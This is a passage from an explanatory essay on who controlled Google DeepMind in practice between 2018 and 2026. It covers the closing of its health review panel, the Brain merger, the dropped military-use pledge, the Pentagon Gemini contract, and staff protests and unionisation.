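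Another problem with relying on influence, which the talks exposed, is that it depends on who holds which job. Hassabis had influence while Page was in charge and lost much of it when Page withdrew. In 2026 Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive. In Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), several engineers said they feared his departure would break down the separation between DeepMind and Google. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind kept its research autonomy. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a report by Semafor that nobody forced Hassabis out and that he had handed over daily operations about a year earlier because he found management unfulfilling. Even on that account, his influence lasted only as long as he wanted the job, and he could not pass his personal standing on to a successor the way a board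 can replace a member who loses interest.

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, who was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes his 2026 campaign against a military contract. He wrote 25 pages of alternative contract language and oversight rules, including a review body, and as a last attempt messaged Hassabis. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says that Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who did not act on the proposal before Google signed. This is Turner's account, and Hassabis may have objected to the deal in private. But an independent board with power over military uses would have given Turner someone to appeal to outside Google's management.

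Some readers of Turner's statement saw Anthropic, a rival AI company, as a counterexample to Hassabis's view. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Why I left Google DeepMind* credited the refusal to Anthropic's structure, in which a small group of independent trustees has the final say. The example is suggestive, but the commenter did not show that the trustees made the decision. Amodei might have refused under any structure, and Mallaby doubts that the refusal made the world safer.

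Hassabis still supports formal oversight. In July 2026, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, he called for a standards body for advanced AI within the US government, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. This fits his verdict if he meant only that a company cannot make AI safe by redesigning its own board. A national regulator could also bind DeepMind's American competitors, which no version of Project Mario would have done.

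## Who controlled DeepMind in practice after the article?

Google owned DeepMind throughout, so DeepMind needed other leverage to resist it. The founders could insist on the terms of the sale, the researchers could threaten to leave, DeepMind could find its own money, and Hassabis could rely on his standing with Google's leaders. Between 2019 and 2026 all of these proved weak, although employees won some smaller disputes.

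### The health unit loses its reviewers

Google announced in November 2018 that it would take over DeepMind's health unit and completed the transfer in September 2019. The unit's main product was Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient showed signs of acute kidney injury. DeepMind had promised in 2016 never to link patients' records to Google's accounts or products. Critics said the takeover broke that promise because Streams would now belong to Google. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the records.

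The hospitals had some power because Google needed each hospital's agreement to take over its contract. DeepMind's employees had no similar right to refuse the move, however much they resented it.

Google also closed the Independent Review Panel, whose nine outside experts had overseen DeepMind's health work since 2016. They could inspect the work and publish their findings but could not block anything. In 2018 they had warned that DeepMind might gain too much power over hospitals that came to depend on it.

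Critics of the takeover saw the panel as a check that the public needed. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator had found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, broke the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients without properly informing them. Outside experts may join such panels partly for their own reputations, but an expert who fears seeming to be there only for show has a good reason to criticise the company in public, and patients can benefit from that criticism whatever prompted it.

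The panel was easy to close because DeepMind had created it voluntarily and no outsider had a right to keep it going. The Ethics Board would have been just as easy to close unless the Review Agreement gave someone the right to keep it going.

### A cancelled council and a founder's exit

Google also set up its own outside advisory board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, but cancelled it on 4 April 2019, nine days after announcing it (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, Vox). The council was to meet four times that year to discuss topics including how AI could be useful to authoritarian states and whether Google should take on military work. More than two thousand employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration.

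The employees won quickly, but Google gave up little because the council had no authority over any product. Their win also left Google with one less source of outside advice on military AI, which many of them later wanted a check on.

DeepMind lost its main advocate of outside oversight the same year. Suleyman, who had led the health work, went on leave in August 2019 and announced in December that he was moving to Google. He either lost his seat on the Ethics Board, if it came with his job at DeepMind, or kept it while working for the company the board was meant to restrain.

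### Who paid for the research

DeepMind's position was weakest financially. It lost £477 million in 2019 on revenue of about £266 million, and Alphabet waived £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it that year. In 2020 revenue roughly tripled and DeepMind reported its first profit. It was also profitable in 2024.

These profits did not make DeepMind independent, because its revenue comes from other Alphabet companies, which pay it for research. If they pay more, DeepMind can go from a loss to a profit without any money from outside the group. If DeepMind had left Alphabet, it would have lost its main customer.

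Alphabet also changed how it reported on DeepMind, which it had listed among its "Other Bets", the businesses it expects to pay off later if at all. From 2023 it counted DeepMind as a corporate cost, to reflect how much its other businesses were using DeepMind's technology, according to Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. A business listed separately is easier to sell or spin out than a department whose work is used across the company.

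### The 2023 merger

In April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the research team behind much of the AI in Google's products. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and Google was trying to catch up. Hassabis became head of the combined unit. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist and stopped managing large teams, two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love.

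The merger therefore gave Hassabis, who had spent years trying to take DeepMind out of Google, a larger organisation and more influence over the company's most important products. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* summarises a report by The Information that he had considered leaving before the merger and disliked the emphasis on commercial products afterwards. He reportedly reorganised the unit to give pure research more weight, which suggests that his standing still gave him control over how the laboratory worked.

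The merger also made the Review Agreement harder to apply. When Hodson described it in 2019, DeepMind was a London company with its own staff. Since 2023, former Brain researchers in California and former DeepMind researchers in London have built the Gemini models together, on Google's computers. If one of those models became an AGI, Google could argue that the team that built it was not DeepMind as the contract defined it. The founders could reply that Google should not escape a promise by reorganising. The outcome would depend on whether the contract covered a merger inside the group.

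### The promise about military uses

DeepMind's founders had made a ban on military uses a condition of the sale. In 2018, employees forced Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then made a company-wide pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Hassabis, Legg and DeepMind also signed a public pledge that year not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

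These promises were already under strain by 2024, when nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations, according to TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop AI Military Contracts* (2024). Their concerns included Project Nimbus, a roughly $1.2 billion cloud-computing deal that Google and Amazon made with the Israeli government in 2021.

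In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its published AI principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. In an interview quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a journalist reminded him that he had signed a contract in 2014 barring Google from using DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis did not dispute that the contract had existed. He said the world had become more dangerous and companies needed to work with governments. He added that "nothing's changed about our principles", which had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risks.

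Turner objects that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that nobody can talk themselves out of it later. That is a fair description of the 2018 wording, which named things Google would not do, whereas weighing benefits and risks rules out nothing in advance. The interview also shows a weakness in the original ban, because a contractual right protects people only while its holder wants to enforce it, and Hassabis, who had bargained for this one, no longer did. It is unclear whether the ban had lapsed by then or Hassabis had agreed to give it up.

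Google still turned down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, even though its submission had succeeded. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, saw records showing that it withdrew after an internal ethics review. So Google's managers could still enforce a limit when a project's purpose was obvious.

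Two months later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. An internal review can do much less about such a deal, because Google approves it once and cannot see most of how Gemini is then used. Under the contract, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

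Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, pointed out that Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's Pentagon contract gave a firmer guarantee on some kinds of domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published less of its text. Google could reply that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing them. That explains why Google signed, but a ban that Google drops once competitors sell to the military offers little of the protection DeepMind's founders had wanted.

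### What employees could do about it

The founders were no longer defending the ban, so opposition was left to the staff. In 2018 thousands of Google employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, several had resigned, and Google had let the contract end. Staff protested again in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of AI researchers had signed a letter to Pichai, and the number of signatories later reached about a thousand. Google went ahead with the work and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

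Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, gave several reasons for the difference. Layoffs had made technology workers less secure in their jobs, and managers thought AI might replace some engineers. After Maven, Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise. A DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one.

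Turner had reached a similar view of mass protest before the deal. He thought Google would hardly notice if a hundred ordinary engineers left, but could not easily replace a few stars. He therefore focused on Dean and organised a petition in which about 250 colleagues asked Dean to stop any deal without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March 2026 Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, the Google signatures made some officials more wary of relying on the company. The employees may therefore have delayed the deal, but they did not stop it or get a binding limit into it.

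Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign. Nobody can verify this, and Pichai might have accepted his resignation. Google lost prominent researchers in 2026, including Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini and went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis and went to Anthropic. Employees attributed such departures mainly to rivals' pay offers and frustration at falling behind. Departures for those reasons give Google cause to raise salaries and speed up its work, but not to change its military contracts.

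Turner resigned in June. In October, Sofia Liguori, a London research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she had stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. According to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), the BBC spoke to several workers that month, some of whom had also recently resigned.

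Other employees stayed and sought a formal right to be heard. On 5 May 2026, staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite (AFP, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026). According to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026), theirs would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service.

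On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, says about 1,000 people would qualify. A union official accused management of treating the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) puts the number of employees at 1,200 and reports that by 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon. They want a collective agreement that would let staff refuse on ethical grounds to work on particular projects.

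Google could not simply ignore such an agreement, as it could a petition. But the agreement would cover only staff in Britain, and Google could give the work to its researchers in California. A right to refuse would therefore protect employees' consciences better than it would control the technology.

Employees have also fought over what they may tell the public. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes growing frustration in the London office with legally binding limits on speech. Some contracts restrict criticism of the company for life. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed its contracts for new employees. Researchers want it to amend the old contracts too.

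### Hassabis steps back

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would move from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman, and that Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, would run the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Dean left the same day to start a company, with Google as an investor. Google said the two moves were unconnected.

Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that some employees noticed nobody had inherited the title of chief executive and saw this as a further loss of influence for the once-independent unit. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called the change a "small step" in a continuing trend, and another said Google had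 been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to Mountain View. The spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. Google also described Hassabis's new role as an expansion.

Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argues that the announcement meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind from day to day. Earlier reporting supports him. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that in June 2025 Pichai had made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to him. Kavukcuoglu was to move from London to California and still answer to Hassabis for his work as chief technology officer. The executive closest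 to Gemini therefore reported to both Pichai and Hassabis for more than a year, until the August change ended his reporting line to Hassabis.

This makes the engineers' account of a gradual shift more convincing than Google's denial, at least for decisions about Gemini. Google may be right that researchers in London still choose much of their own work. But that freedom doesn't give them a say over who uses the results, and Google signed the Pentagon deal while Hassabis was still chief executive.
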